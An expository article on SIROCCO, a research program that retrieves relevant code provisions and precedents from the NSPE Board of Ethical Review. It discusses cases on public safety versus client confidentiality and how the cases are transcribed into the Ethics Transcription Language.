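# SIROCCO and the retrieval of engineering ethics precedents from the NSPE Board of Ethical Review

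## The review board, its opinions and the task set for SIROCCO

SIROCCO is a computer program that finds precedents in engineering ethics. Bruce McLaren built it at the University of Pittsburgh in the late 1990s, working with Kevin Ashley. A user describes an ethical problem an engineer has faced, and the program returns clauses from a professional code of ethics and earlier cases that may be relevant, but it does not judge the engineer. The code and the cases both come from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association whose Board of Ethical Review has published opinions on engineers' conduct since the 1950s.

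### The board and its code

NSPE created the board in 1954 to give expert opinion on how the society's code applies to specific circumstances. The NSPE president appoints its seven members, all of whom are licensed. McLaren and Ashley (1999), in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, counted over 400 published cases; NSPE now counts more than 650. Their subjects include gifts, political contributions, plagiarism, criticism of another engineer, and backing out of a job after accepting it.

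The board considers a set of stated facts, in which people are given names like "Engineer A", and gives its view of what the code requires of them. It is not a court, and legal authority rests with the states, which license engineers. Their registration laws include ethical rules in varying detail, as NSPE (2021) notes in its *Ethics Reference Guide*.

NSPE had a set of canons by 1946 and adopted the present code in 1964, and it has gone on revising it. The July 2019 revision has three parts:

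| Part | Contents | On public safety | On loyalty to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Fundamental Canons | 6 canons | I.1: hold public safety, health and welfare paramount | I.4: act as a faithful agent or trustee |
| II. Rules of Practice | 5 rules with 19 lettered clauses | II.1.a: notify the client and other authorities when overruled and life or property is in danger | II.1.c: reveal nothing without the client's consent, with exceptions |
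| III. Professional Obligations | 9 obligations with 30 lettered clauses | III.2.b: neither complete nor sign plans that violate engineering standards | III.4: keep the client's business and technical affairs confidential |

The first five canons are repeated almost word for word as the headings of the five rules of practice, and the lettered clauses under each rule make it more specific. Each numbered or lettered clause is a provision. McLaren and Ashley reported 74 provisions in 1999; the 2019 text has 69, counting every canon, heading and lettered clause. A federal court made NSPE rescind a former section that prohibited competitive bidding, along with every opinion that interpreted it, so an old opinion may rest on a rule that no longer exists.

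### Two opinions about dangerous secrets

An opinion consists of facts, a question, a discussion, references to provisions and a conclusion. Case 90-5 (the first number is the year) is short enough to show all five parts.

Tenants sued the owner of their apartment building over defects that affected the quality of use. The owner's attorney hired Engineer A to inspect the building and testify for the owner. Engineer A found serious structural defects that the suit had not mentioned and that he believed were an immediate threat to the tenants. He reported them to the attorney, who told him to keep the information confidential because it was part of a lawsuit. Engineer A complied. The question is whether this was ethical, given that an attorney had told him the law required his silence.

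In the discussion, which NSPE publishes in full, the board first recalled Case 84-5, in which an engineer recommended a full-time on-site representative because the construction phase was potentially dangerous. The client thought this too costly, and the engineer went ahead with the job anyway. The board found a violation of II.1.a. It contrasted this with Case 82-2, in which an engineer inspected a house for a prospective buyer and sent a copy of his report to the real estate firm handling the sale. He meant no harm, but the board found against him because the client's right to confidentiality came first.

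The board therefore had one precedent that favored safety and one that favored silence, and it decided in favor of safety. Provision II.1.c forbids disclosure "except as authorized or required by law or this Code", and the board read the exception as covering danger to the public, which engineers have both a right and a responsibility to report. It concluded that Engineer A acted unethically by not reporting the defects directly to the tenants and the public authorities.

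The board's reason for distinguishing Case 82-2 seems weak. It said that the owner and his attorney had no conflict of interest over the information, but the people who ought to have received it were the tenants, who were the owner's opponents in court. The board could have made a better distinction by noting that the house in 82-2 was in generally good condition and nobody's life depended on the report. When it described the tenants' case in a much later opinion, the board left out the point about the owner and attorney and said simply that the duty to protect the public pre-empted the duty of confidentiality. It also pointed out that the attorney's reason had been false, since the tenants had made no safety-related complaint.

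McLaren and Ashley's 1999 paper uses a less clear-cut instance of the same conflict, Case 92-6, as its worked example. Technician A works for an environmental consulting firm. His supervisor, Engineer B, sends him to sample the contents of drums on a client's property. From past experience, Technician A thinks analysis would most likely show hazardous waste, and he knows the law would then require certain steps for transport and disposal, including notice to federal and state authorities. He asks Engineer B what to do with the samples, and Engineer B tells him only to document that they exist. Because the client does other business with the firm, Engineer B plans to tell the client where the drums are and do nothing else. He then tells the client that the drums contain "questionable material" and suggests removing them, and the client has another firm take the material away.

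Engineer B gave the client limited information and left out what his technician believed. The board held that his obligation to the public overrode his obligation to the client, and that he should have been more forthright and reported the potential hazard to the client or to the appropriate authorities. But nobody had confirmed the hazard, and Engineer B had told the client something, so this case is harder to decide directly from the code than the apartment building case.

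### Why deduction does not get there

Someone could write the two duties as conditionals. If an engineer knows of a danger to the public, he must report it. If he learned something in a client's service and the client has not consented, he must not disclose it. Both conditions hold in Case 90-5, so it follows that Engineer A must report the defects and also that he must not.

The exception in II.1.c does not by itself answer her question. It permits disclosure where the code requires it, and she is trying to determine whether the code requires it here.

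The code ranks public safety above an engineer's other duties by calling it "paramount", and that ranking gives the board's answer in Case 90-5. But the ranking applies only once somebody has decided that public safety is at stake, and the code sets no threshold for that decision. It doesn't say whether a technician's informed guess about some drums is enough, or whether it is still enough after the supervisor has dropped a hint to the client. Counting every conceivable risk would leave little of the duty of confidentiality, while counting only proven danger would have left Engineer B with nothing to report.

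The board's conclusion is sensible, but it does not follow from the wording of the more specific provisions alone either. In the text that NSPE now prints beneath the opinion, II.1.a applies when "engineers' judgment is overruled under circumstances that endanger life or property". It is unclear whether the attorney overruled Engineer A's judgment, because he did not dispute the defects but told Engineer A to keep quiet about them. The provision then calls for notice to the client and "such other authority as may be appropriate", yet the board's conclusion first names the tenants, who are not an authority.

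Philosophers of law call such terms open-textured because their meaning is clear in central cases but unsettled at the edges, however carefully they are drafted. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) attributes the general problem to a gap between abstract, open-textured principles and concrete facts. The board has come to much the same view from practice. In the case of an engineer who had warned a town supervisor about a danger and got no action, it wrote that there is "no black and white standard" for such cases and that each depends on its facts.

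*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), a book chapter with the same title as an overview article by McLaren, goes further and states that first-order logic, the standard formal language for deduction, is not applicable to ethical reasoning. That claim is stronger than the argument needs. First-order logic can derive the conclusion in two lines once somebody has decided that an order to keep silent counts as overruling an engineer's judgment, and that safety outranks confidentiality on these facts, but it does not supply those decisions. The chapter also argues that the task is difficult because there is no general agreement on which ethical theory is best, so a programmer who starts from Kant or from utilitarianism has taken a side before writing any code.

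### Defining a principle by its cases

An *intensional* definition of a term gives the conditions for its use, as when an even number is defined as an integer divisible by two. An *extensional* definition lists the things the term covers, as in defining the inner planets as Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. For a provision *P* of the code, an intensional definition would be a condition *C* such that *P* applies to a situation *s* exactly when *C*(*s*) is true. McLaren thinks such a condition is difficult, if not impossible, to supply in a form that allows deduction. An extensional definition would instead list the situations *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ to which the board has applied *P*, together with the facts it gave as its reasons.

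When the board explains a conclusion, it ties provisions to particular facts, in several recurring ways. Its explanations form a growing list of examples of how the provisions apply. McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, investigated hundreds of opinions and hypothesized that these explanations define the principles extensionally over time. They call this *operationalizing*, which means making an abstract principle usable by linking it to facts.

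On this view, the meaning of "hold paramount the safety of the public" includes particular cases, such as one about an apartment building with structural defects and one about a client with some drums. It also includes Case 89-7, in which an engineer learned of electrical and mechanical deficiencies that could injure a building's occupants. He told his client and mentioned the conversation briefly in his report, but told no third party because of the terms of his agreement.

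The approach descends from casuistry, a long tradition of moral reasoning that settles a problem by comparing it with paradigm cases. But a finite list of situations does not cover a new one, *s*ₙ₊₁. The board's application of II.1.a to an apartment building does not show whether it applies to a bridge or a batch of test results, unless there is some way to judge whether the new situation is enough like the old one.

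The two kinds of definition also overlap somewhat. The board does state general rules, such as its remark in Case 90-5 that engineers must speak up whenever public health and safety is endangered. A reader could apply that rule without considering the facts about the apartment building, but she would still have to decide what counts as endangered, and for that she would probably go back to the cases.

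### Programs that decide and programs that fetch

Case-based reasoning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with this kind of comparison. A program keeps a library of past problems and their solutions. Given a new problem, it finds similar ones and reuses their solutions, with changes where the circumstances differ. The proceedings containing McLaren and Ashley's 1999 paper, edited by Althoff, Bergmann and Branting, include a simple example by Lei, Babka and Garanito on building foundations. Given soil data from a new construction site, their program finds the most similar borehole on record, looks up the piles that engineers drove and tested there, and proposes a load for the new site.

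That program answers the question it is given, as do some legal programs. Brüninghaus and Ashley (2006), for example, worked on predicting the outcome of legal cases from their text. Other programs provide findings for a person to use but don't answer the question themselves. BankXX, which McLaren and Ashley discuss as a forerunner, searches a network of legal theories and cases for material that lawyers could use to help one side in a dispute.

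SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes) is a retrieval program. McLaren and Ashley use "codes" to mean provisions. A person rewrites a new situation from ordinary English into a restricted language and marks the conduct whose ethics is in doubt. SIROCCO then returns past cases and provisions that look relevant, as the frame for an analysis. McLaren and Ashley state that it "is not intended to reach conclusions". Given the drums of Case 92-6, a useful answer would include provision I.1 and Case 89-7, which they regard as highly relevant. The user would still have to work out whether Engineer B did wrong.

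The nature of ethical problems is one reason for this restraint. A lawsuit ends with a win for one side or the other, so a program that predicts outcomes chooses between two answers. McLaren and Ashley point out that ethical problems are not limited to two solutions, and that engineering ethics has a less explicit model of argument than law. Engineer B, for example, could have told the client everything, gone to the authorities, or had the samples analysed first. The restraint also has a practical advantage, because the board lists the provisions and cases it relied on, and a researcher can check the program's suggestions against that list without having to settle any ethical question.

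Engineers needed such a program. The procedure in NSPE's study guide has engineers in difficulty consider whether colleagues have met similar situations and, at a later step, consult the board's cases. They can search the society's database by subject, keyword, year and section of the code, which works if they already know which section matters or which words the board used. An engineer who finds suspicious drums has no reason to type in "apartment" or "attorney", although Case 90-5 centers on the same conflict. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (2027), a book chapter on a successor to SIROCCO called ProEthica, still describes the search for relevant precedents as mostly manual work.

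### How the project developed

McLaren and Ashley had already written an ethics program, Truth-Teller, which compared pairs of cases about telling the truth. They came to think it described cases too thinly, because it recorded the issues a case raised and they now wanted a record of what happened and in what order. The order often matters. For example, Engineer B's reticence looks worse because he had already heard the technician's suspicions.

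The 1999 paper, which they presented at a conference at Seeon Monastery in Germany, describes work in progress. They had transcribed 64 of the board's cases. The first of the two planned search stages was running, and they had begun to program the second. The part that would frame an analysis existed only as a design. They meant to offer the finished program to practising engineers and students, and eventually to build it into a tutoring system.

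McLaren's doctoral dissertation followed in the same year, and the 2000 conference paper presented the first evidence that the board's explanations help predict which provisions and cases are relevant. The 2003 journal article set out in full the hypothesis that extensionally defined principles, together with the past cases the board cited, can help predict the principles and cases relevant to a new problem. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006), McLaren, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the field and discussed two case-based programs in detail.

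The hypothesis is narrower than the talk of defining principles might suggest, because the board's explanations could help a program guess the right provisions even if they fell well short of defining what those provisions mean.

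## How board opinions tie provisions to facts

Each opinion lists the provisions that the board considered. In Case 84-5, an engineer asked for a full-time representative during a dangerous construction phase, then carried on without one when the client objected to the cost. The list shows that II.1.a has some bearing on the case, but not whether the board considered it because of the danger, the cost, or the engineer's decision to carry on. The reader has to find the reason in the board's explanation, and McLaren's claim is about those explanations.

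McLaren holds that the links the board's opinions make between provisions and facts "in effect" amount to extensional definitions. McLaren and Ashley formed this idea from reading the opinions, then built SIROCCO to model it. The claim is about how the board writes, so it could be true even if the program had performed poorly.

The board lists the provisions that bear on a case. When it also explains its reasoning, it ties each provision to particular facts of the case, called the *critical facts*. To see whether a provision bears on a new case, a reader can look for facts similar to the critical facts in earlier opinions and disregard the other details of those cases. With only the lists of provisions, she would have to compare whole cases, and a safety case about a client who wants to save money resembles many cases that have nothing to do with safety.

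"Bears on" is a weak relation, which limits what the list could define. Confidentiality bears on both Case 82-2, where the engineer violated it by sending a home inspection report to a real estate firm, and Case 90-5, where the board held that it did not excuse an engineer's silence about a dangerous apartment building. Both cases belong in a list of situations where an engineer should consider confidentiality, even though the engineer should have disclosed the information only in the second. The list could define at most when the duty is worth considering, not what it requires. That may be enough for SIROCCO, because the program does not reach conclusions.

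### How the board makes a link

McLaren calls a recurring way of tying a provision to facts an *operationalization technique*. The board's opinions on danger and secrecy contain several of these techniques, though another reader might classify them differently.

Sometimes the board matches a phrase in the code to an event. The current wording of II.1.a applies when someone has "overruled" an engineer's judgment in dangerous circumstances. The client in Case 84-5 would not pay for a precaution, and the attorney in Case 90-5 told the engineer to keep quiet, but neither seems to have disputed the engineering. If the board meant II.1.a to apply to both, then a person can overrule an engineer while accepting everything he says about the danger, which a reader would not easily get from the word itself.

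The board treats its own earlier cases in much the same way. Case 82-2 involved a house, a buyer and a real estate firm. In 1990 the board had to decide how far the case reached, and it held that the case did not cover an engineer who knows that a building may injure its tenants. That decision limited Case 82-2, whatever the board had intended in 1982. Like a provision, a past case does not specify how to apply it to new facts, and the board settles this by following the case or declining to follow it. This is presumably why McLaren's title refers to defining principles *and cases*. Ashley (2004), in *Capturing the Dialectic between Principles and Cases*, describes a two-way relation in which principles inform the decisions in particular cases and those decisions inform the principles.

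Other links involve two provisions. In Case 92-6, which involved the drums, the board ranked two duties on particular facts, holding that Engineer B's obligation to the public overrode his obligation to his client. In Case 90-5, the board relied on the exception in II.1.c, which it read as covering danger to the public, so the duty of confidentiality did not extend to the defects. The tenants would have been warned under either approach, but the difference matters if an engineer later finds a danger that is real but very small. If the duties compete, he can argue that confidentiality should prevail, but if the exception removes the duty of confidentiality, he has to claim that a very small danger is no danger to the public at all. A collection of links for public safety alone would lose this difference if it did not record what public safety competed against.

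### Case 90-5, fact by fact

The table shows how much sorting it takes to link one duty to the facts of a case. The duty is to put public safety first, stated in canon I.1 and more specifically in II.1.a. For each fact of Case 90-5, the table gives a reasonable reading of what it contributed to the board's reasoning and lists any counterpart in the later Case 92-6.

| Fact in Case 90-5 | Its part in the reasoning | Nearest fact in Case 92-6 |
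|---|---|---|
| Tenants sue over defects that affect quality of use | Background | None |
| The owner's attorney hires Engineer A | Explains why confidentiality comes up at all | A client engages Engineer B's firm |
| Engineer A finds serious structural defects and believes the tenants are in immediate danger | Critical: brings in public safety | Technician A thinks the drums probably hold hazardous waste, but nobody has tested them |
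| The tenants' suit does not mention these defects | Not needed for the duty, though it undermines the attorney's reason for silence | None |
| Engineer A tells the attorney | Does not discharge the duty | Engineer B tells the client about "questionable material" |
| The attorney tells him to keep the matter confidential | Critical: sets the two duties against each other | No exact match; the client asks for nothing |
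| Engineer A complies | Critical: the conduct that the board condemned | Engineer B does not report the suspected hazard |

Most details of the lawsuit are left out. So is the attorney's profession, even though the board was asked whether an attorney's word about the law made a difference and answered that it didn't. The remaining facts are that a person knows of a danger through work for a client, someone on the client's side wants the person to keep quiet, and the person does.

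Someone who knew only this link and then read about the drums would have good reason to suggest the public safety provisions, with confidentiality as the opposing consideration. The board went on to discuss that conflict. The match is imperfect because nobody confirmed the hazard in the drums, and nobody on the client's side asked Engineer B to stay silent. He decided by himself to say little, apparently because the client gave his firm other business.

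Whether that second difference matters depends on how the reader words the critical fact. The drums case has no corresponding fact if the wording is "the client's attorney demands silence" or "the client's representative demands silence", but the two cases match if it is "the engineer has a reason connected with the client for not speaking". All three wordings are true of Case 90-5. The board held that the attorney's instruction made no difference, which excludes the narrowest wording, but it did not choose between the other two. A link between a provision and a fact therefore does not by itself determine how broadly to describe the fact, and someone has to choose a level of description before comparing two cases.

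A definition built from the critical facts that several cases share works only up to a point. In Case 89-7, the terms of an agreement kept the engineer quiet about a building's deficiencies. Together with Case 90-5, this suggests a three-part condition: the engineer knows of a danger to people in a building, he has been bound or told to keep it confidential, and he tells no one outside.

Case 92-6 involves neither a building nor an instruction to keep quiet. Case 84-5 involves no secrecy, since that engineer's fault was to continue the job after the client had refused a precaution. The four cases therefore share only a danger to other people and an engineer who did less about it than he might have, which is hardly more informative than canon I.1 itself. The separate links contain much more information than what they have in common, which is a decent argument for McLaren's decision to work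 from the links. A new case may closely resemble one of the four and only remotely resemble the rest.

### Can a list of applications define a principle?

The list may merely record what the board has done, because more than one principle fits the same cases. Cases 89-7 and 90-5, for example, fit both the principle that engineers must report dangers to people and the principle that they must report dangers in buildings. These principles give different advice about the drums in Case 92-6. That case rules out the principle about buildings, but not a principle about buildings and drums, which would fit until the board decided a case about a bridge. However long the list becomes, some implausible principle will agree with every case on it and give the wrong answer in the next.

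Nobody takes the principle about buildings and drums seriously, because the board has explained that it was worried about people being hurt. A bare list of cases could not convey this. The explanations pick out features such as danger and concealment, and each such feature is a condition for applying a principle, even if a rough and partial one. McLaren's extensional definitions therefore contain some intensional definition, and they probably wouldn't be of much use without it.

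The mixture does not remove all of the original difficulty, because the features use words like "serious" and "immediate", and someone must still decide whether a technician's suspicion about some drums is serious. Harris (2004), in *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*, sorts the issues in a case into factual, conceptual, application and moral ones. What "danger to the public" means is a conceptual issue. Whether the drums are such a danger is an application issue, and two engineers could disagree about it even if they agreed on the meaning. They might also disagree about what is in the drums, which is a factual issue that no precedent will settle. The board's links look most useful for application issues, because they show how the board has applied such terms before, though they give no formula for applying them.

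Harris classes casuistry among the "bottom-up" techniques, which rely on moral intuitions rather than moral theories. Before they have any general principle about public safety, people can see that it is wrong to leave tenants in a building that may collapse. On the casuist's account, the principle summarizes such judgments and gets its content from them. A casuist would therefore reject the complaint that a list of applications only records use, because a definition would have nothing else to capture.

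The board's decisions do not settle what the code means. If they did, the board could never misapply the code, and criticism of its opinions would make no sense. But one can sensibly say that the board gave a poor reason in Case 90-5 when it said that the owner and his attorney had no conflict of interest over the defects. A casuist can reply that critics of one decision always rely on other decisions. This is partly right, since the quickest way to see that the board had a better reason available is to compare the apartment building in Case 90-5 with the sound house in Case 82-2. But critics also rely on the code, which calls public safety "paramount", and the board starts from that ranking when it decides cases.

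The opinions also pose a practical difficulty for casuists, who reason outward from paradigm cases on which everyone agrees. According to NSPE, the board reviews ethical dilemmas submitted by engineers, public officials and members of the public. People don't usually submit a question when they are sure of the answer, so the opinions are likely to include many borderline cases and few paradigms. As a definition of the code, they would therefore offer the fewest examples where its meaning is clearest.

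Legal theorists disagree about a similar question. Some take a legal principle to be the best justification anyone can give for the settled decisions. Others think that later courts should presume the reasoning in earlier cases to be correct and depart from it only when they are confident it was wrong, and that principles emerge from this process. McLaren's approach is closer to the second view, because he uses the links that the board itself made. A theorist looking for the best justification would feel free to replace the board's reasons with better ones.

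McLaren needs to win this argument less than the casuist does, because the hypothesis he tested is only about prediction, and a mere record can support predictions. A pharmacy's records would help someone guess what a doctor will prescribe for the next patient with a sore throat, but they don't define a sore throat. Good predictions are evidence that the board's explanations carry information about what it will cite, but they don't show that the explanations give the code its meaning. The phrase "in effect" is probably best read as conceding this.

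Ashley makes a bolder claim, reporting that an experiment with the retrieval program demonstrated that the dialectical relationship between principles and cases exists. This seems more than a retrieval experiment can establish. A program might find relevant provisions more accurately with the board's links because each decision reshapes the principles for the next one, or because the board habitually cites the same provisions and cases whenever danger comes up. The experiment's results would look much the same either way. Reading the opinions in order provides better evidence for Ashley's view, because it shows how an individual case changes over time, as when Case 82-2 acquired a limit in 1990.

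### When reasons change or opinions disagree

McLaren and Ashley describe definitions that develop over time, but the list of opinions behind a definition can shrink as well as grow. The rescinded opinions on competitive bidding are one example. NSPE also offers the pre-1980 opinions in *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, its collection of all its published opinions, "solely for historic purposes". It warns that they may no longer be valid, citing changes in the code and in legal and regulatory requirements.

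Legal changes are easy to overlook because they can weaken the link between a provision and the facts even if the code and the opinion stay the same. In Case 92-6, Technician A knew that the law would require notice to federal and state authorities if the drums held hazardous waste. If that law were no longer in force, the case would be a weaker precedent for telling the authorities, even though its facts and the wording of the provisions had not changed. A program that compared only facts and provisions would not detect this change.

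The board can also keep a conclusion and change its reasons, as it did when its later summary of Case 90-5 left out the point about the owner and his attorney. In the notation above, the same provision and case now have two sets of critical facts, *F* and *F*′. *F* is the better record of what the board thought in 1990, but *F*′ is probably better for predicting the board's next opinion, since the current members are more likely to repeat the recent version. If both sets are kept, a new case might match Case 90-5 because of a reason that the board seems to have dropped.

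Outright disagreement between opinions is hard to identify. The board found that one engineer should have said less (Case 82-2) and another should have said more (Case 90-5), but it kept both opinions by finding a difference in their facts. It can nearly always do this, because no two cases have the same facts. It also has some reason to try. Professional ethics applies precedent on a principle of consistent treatment, as Rauch (2025) notes in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, and the board would look arbitrary if it announced that it had decided two like cases differently. But NSPE says that the board considers its members' practical experience alongside the code and the precedents, and that experience changes as the members change. Little of it will appear in the opinions as a link between a provision and a fact, so some shifts in the board's views will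 look unexplained to anyone who has only the links.

If the board decided two cases with the same critical facts in opposite ways, an extensional definition of what the code requires would be contradictory, because its list of violations would both include and exclude the same conduct. A definition of relevance would remain consistent, since the same provisions would bear on both cases. An engineer who asked which precedents to read would want to see both opinions, especially because they disagreed.

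## How a case is written down for the program

People write cases for SIROCCO in the Ethics Transcription Language (ETL), a restricted language that McLaren and Ashley designed. The person who transcribes a case, whom they call the case enterer, has to choose how broadly to describe each fact, and ETL's fixed vocabulary limits her choice. In 1999, McLaren and Ashley counted 70 types of actor and object, 190 *fact primitives* (standard actions and events) and 11 time relations.

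### From a paragraph of English to fourteen facts

The person entering a case first lists the people, organizations and things in it and gives each one a type, because names like "Engineer A" carry no information. In the transcript of Case 92-6 that McLaren and Ashley published, Technician A is an engineering technician, Engineer B is an engineering manager and the client is a client firm. The client's site and the technician's samples represent the drums, which are not listed themselves.

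She then writes the *fact chronology*, a numbered list of short sentences in roughly the order of events. Each sentence is built around one main fact primitive, which is a verb phrase such as "hires the services of". A primitive works like a mathematical function with up to three arguments. The first argument is the subject and must be an actor or an object. The others can also be whole phrases with their own primitives, which is how ETL handles speech and belief. For example, this is the structure of the fact that Technician A tells his supervisor what he suspects:

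*informs-that*(Technician A, Engineer B, *believes*(Technician A, *may-be-hazardous-material*(Samples)))

Finally, she gives every fact at least one time relation and marks the *questioned facts*, which are the conduct whose ethics is in doubt.

The published transcript has 14 facts. The table shows ten of them, with names and time relations shortened and primitives in italics. The other four are that the client owns the site (1), Technician A works for Firm X (3), and the client later hires another firm (13), which removes the material (14).

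| No. | Fact | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Client Y *hires the services of* Firm X | After 1 starts |
| 4 | Technician A *has supervisor* Engineer B | During 3 |
| 5 | Technician A *collects test samples* Samples *from* Site | During 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Technician A *believes* (Samples *may be hazardous material*) | After 5 ends |
| 7 | Technician A *knows* (Site *may be hazardous to safety*) | After 5 ends, at the same time as 6 |
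| 8 | Technician A *knows* (Authority *should be informed about the hazard*) | At the same time as 7 |
| 9 | Technician A *informs* Engineer B *that* (Technician A *believes* (Samples *may be hazardous material*)) | After 6 ends |
| 10 | Engineer B *instructs* Technician A *to* (Technician A *records the existence of* Samples) | After 9 ends |
| 11 | Engineer B *provides limited information to* Client Y *regarding* Site (questioned) | After 10 ends |
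| 12 | Engineer B *does not inform* Client Y *that* (Technician A *believes* (Samples *may be hazardous material*)) (questioned) | Part of 11 |

Facts 11 and 12 are the questioned facts because they most closely match the questions the board set out to answer. A SIROCCO user with a new problem has no board questions to work from, so she has to pick out the doubtful conduct herself.

Conduct is harder to record when it is an omission. The board's statement of the facts never mentions that Engineer B kept the technician's belief from the client. The enterer inferred this from what he did tell the client. He also left many other things unsaid, and she recorded this omission, as fact 12, because she could see that the client might have been entitled to the information. An engineer who saw nothing wrong with a vague warning would probably leave fact 12 out, although that engineer may be the one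 who most needs to see the precedents.

### Recording the order of events

The eleven time relations include "occurs during", "occurs as part of" and "immediately after the conclusion of". Some include a length of time, so the person entering a case can write that one event happened several months after another. A label also marks facts that were already true when the story began.

To help people entering cases use the primitives consistently, McLaren and Ashley divided them into three types. *Events* are short, *states* last a relatively long time, and *terminating events* typically end a state. "Is employed by" is a state, and it suits Case 92-6 because Technician A's job is the setting for everything else. The event "accepts an offer of employment from" would better suit an opinion about an engineer who accepts a job and then backs out.

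The most critical ordering in Case 92-6, according to McLaren and Ashley, is that Engineer B gives the client an incomplete account (11 and 12) after Technician A has informed him (9). If the order were reversed, Engineer B would have told the client as much as he knew, and the question would be whether he should have gone back to the client later. Legal and ethical programs that McLaren and Ashley reviewed, including their own Truth-Teller, did not let users record such an order. In *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?* (2011), they expected the order of facts to become more important as researchers began to represent legal cases as narratives.

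The relations are easy to misuse, and even the published transcript contains an odd example. It places fact 9 after the *conclusion* of fact 6, which literally means that Technician A stops believing the samples may be hazardous before he tells Engineer B that he believes it. The relation makes sense only if "believes" means "comes to believe". The relation "after the start of" was available and would have avoided the problem.

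### Hierarchies of facts and provisions

With 190 primitives to choose from, two people entering cases can easily choose different ones for similar conduct. McLaren and Ashley therefore arranged the primitives in a *fact hierarchy*, which groups them into broader and broader classes. "Hires the services of" and "employs" are different primitives, but both belong to the class "Work as an Employed or Contract Professional Engineer". A program that compares classes will match a client who hires an engineering firm with a firm that employs a technician, a match it would miss if it compared only exact primitives.

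Whether an employee and a contractor should match depends on the ethical problem. An engineer who discovers a danger has much the same reason to report it in either role. But a contractor often has several clients whose interests can differ, so the distinction could matter in a conflict-of-interest case. The hierarchy uses the same classes for every problem, so it cannot adjust for this. McLaren and Ashley built it by analyzing the board's opinions, and its classes reflect the actions and events that typically come up there.

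A second hierarchy groups the provisions by subject. Provision I.1, which puts public safety first, is one of eight in a group called "Duty to the Public". The code's numbering does not show such connections well, since provisions on public safety appear in all three of its parts. McLaren and Ashley adapted their groups from a subject list that NSPE published, so this hierarchy relies less on their own judgment than the one for facts.

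### What a stored case adds

A new problem consists of the typed actors and objects, the chronology and the questioned facts. For a case in SIROCCO's library, the person entering it also records the board's conclusions and the provisions and earlier cases that the board cited to justify them.

The enterer also records how the board tied each provision to the facts, in what McLaren and Ashley call a *code instantiation*. This links a provision to a questioned fact, to certain critical facts, and to the order in which those facts occurred. The following example for Case 92-6 is an illustration and does not come from their paper:

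- Provision: I.1, hold public safety paramount
- Questioned fact: 12, Engineer B does not tell the client what the technician believes
- Critical facts: 6, the technician believes the samples may be hazardous, and 9, he informs Engineer B
- Order: 6, then 9, then 12

The other facts in the chronology, such as who owns the site, are left out. Together, the instantiations of I.1 in all the stored cases form SIROCCO's extensional definition of that provision.

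In Case 92-6, the board ranked one duty above another, a technique McLaren and Ashley call "Define Code Superiority". Such a ranking does not fit neatly into this format. A code instantiation concerns a single provision, so the person entering the case would need to record the ranking somewhere else.

Writing a code instantiation also takes more interpretation than copying a list of citations. The board doesn't number its facts or label any of them critical, so two careful readers of the same discussion could choose different critical facts. The judgment of the person entering the case therefore affects both its chronology and its links.

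### Entering cases over the web

By 1999, at least six people in different parts of the United States had entered 35 of the library's 64 cases through a website that McLaren and Ashley had set up.

A guide on the site took enterers through the steps in order, and a reference section contained the vocabulary and 47 transcribed cases to use as models. The entry for each term described its use, pointed to related terms and linked to examples in other cases. When an enterer submitted a transcript, a program checked its structure and syntax and translated it into SIROCCO's internal format. An enterer who could not find a suitable term used the existing ones as best she could and could report the gap. McLaren and Ashley then added new terms when they thought it appropriate. They observed that the vocabulary seemed to have stopped growing. This is mildly encouraging, although enterers might only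 have learned to manage with the existing terms.

The tally of primitives for Case 89-7 includes "writes paper/article", apparently as the closest available match for the engineer's report on the building. The difference matters because the case is about confidentiality, and a report is for a client while an article is for the public.

The syntax check could catch a missing time relation but not a misleading choice of facts. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that enterers may produce different transcripts of the same case. Enterers have to decide which facts are relevant, whether to add facts that the text only implies, whether to split a sentence into several facts, and which of several near-synonyms to use. For instance, an enterer could reasonably have left out the removal of the material in facts 13 and 14 as irrelevant.

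McLaren and Ashley report no measure of how closely different people's transcripts of the same case agree. One test would be to give several people the same opinion and compare their transcripts, or to see whether SIROCCO retrieved the same precedents from each. Their 1999 experiment used one transcript of each case and compared exact matching with matching at broader levels of the fact hierarchy. They conclude from it that retrieval is "not overly sensitive to small variations in case description". However, the result bears on how finely a program should compare facts, and gives little reason to think that two engineers with the same problem would get the same answer.

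Hindsight may also cause inconsistency. A person who enters a library case can consult the board's full opinion, including its reasons, and may unintentionally choose facts that suit those reasons. An engineer entering a new problem has no opinion to consult. Library cases might therefore resemble one another more than they resemble users' problems, and the 1999 paper describes no precaution against this.

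### What the transcript of Case 92-6 leaves out

The easiest way to see what transcription costs is to compare the fourteen facts with the board's own account.

Engineer B's motive, the client's other business with the firm, is missing from the encoded case, although it is probably the least flattering detail. Someone entering the case could add a fact about the other business but would have trouble connecting it to his reticence. All eleven relations between facts concern time, so none means "because". The subject of a fact must also be an actor or an object, so a fact cannot state directly that one event led to another. The omission might matter in practice, since keeping quiet to protect the firm's other business could also raise a question about conflicts of interest.

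The version written for the program also omits a detail in Engineer B's favor, his suggestion that the client remove the drums. Fact 11 records only that he provided limited information.

ETL preserves some of the doubt in a case. It distinguishes what a person believes from what he knows, and "may be hazardous" is weaker than "is hazardous." But Technician A thought, from experience, that analysis would *most likely* show hazardous waste, and fact 6 would be the same for a beginner with a vague worry. The transcript therefore omits how strong his suspicion was, which is much of what makes the case difficult.

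The grammar also expresses degree poorly. It allows four modifiers, "partially", "substantially", "limited" and "extensive", and none of them distinguishes an immediate danger from a remote one. Someone entering the apartment building case would therefore struggle to convey its urgency.

The transcript also makes some facts more definite than they were in the board's statement. Technician A knew that the law would require notice to the authorities *if* the material turned out to be hazardous waste. Fact 8 omits both the condition and the law, and records only that he knows an authority should be informed. The change in fact 9 matters more. The board says that Technician A asked Engineer B what to do with the samples, but not that he told Engineer B what he suspected. The enterer reasonably inferred that he did, since Engineer B later warned the client about "questionable material". The ordering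 that McLaren and Ashley consider most critical depends on fact 9, and therefore on this inference.

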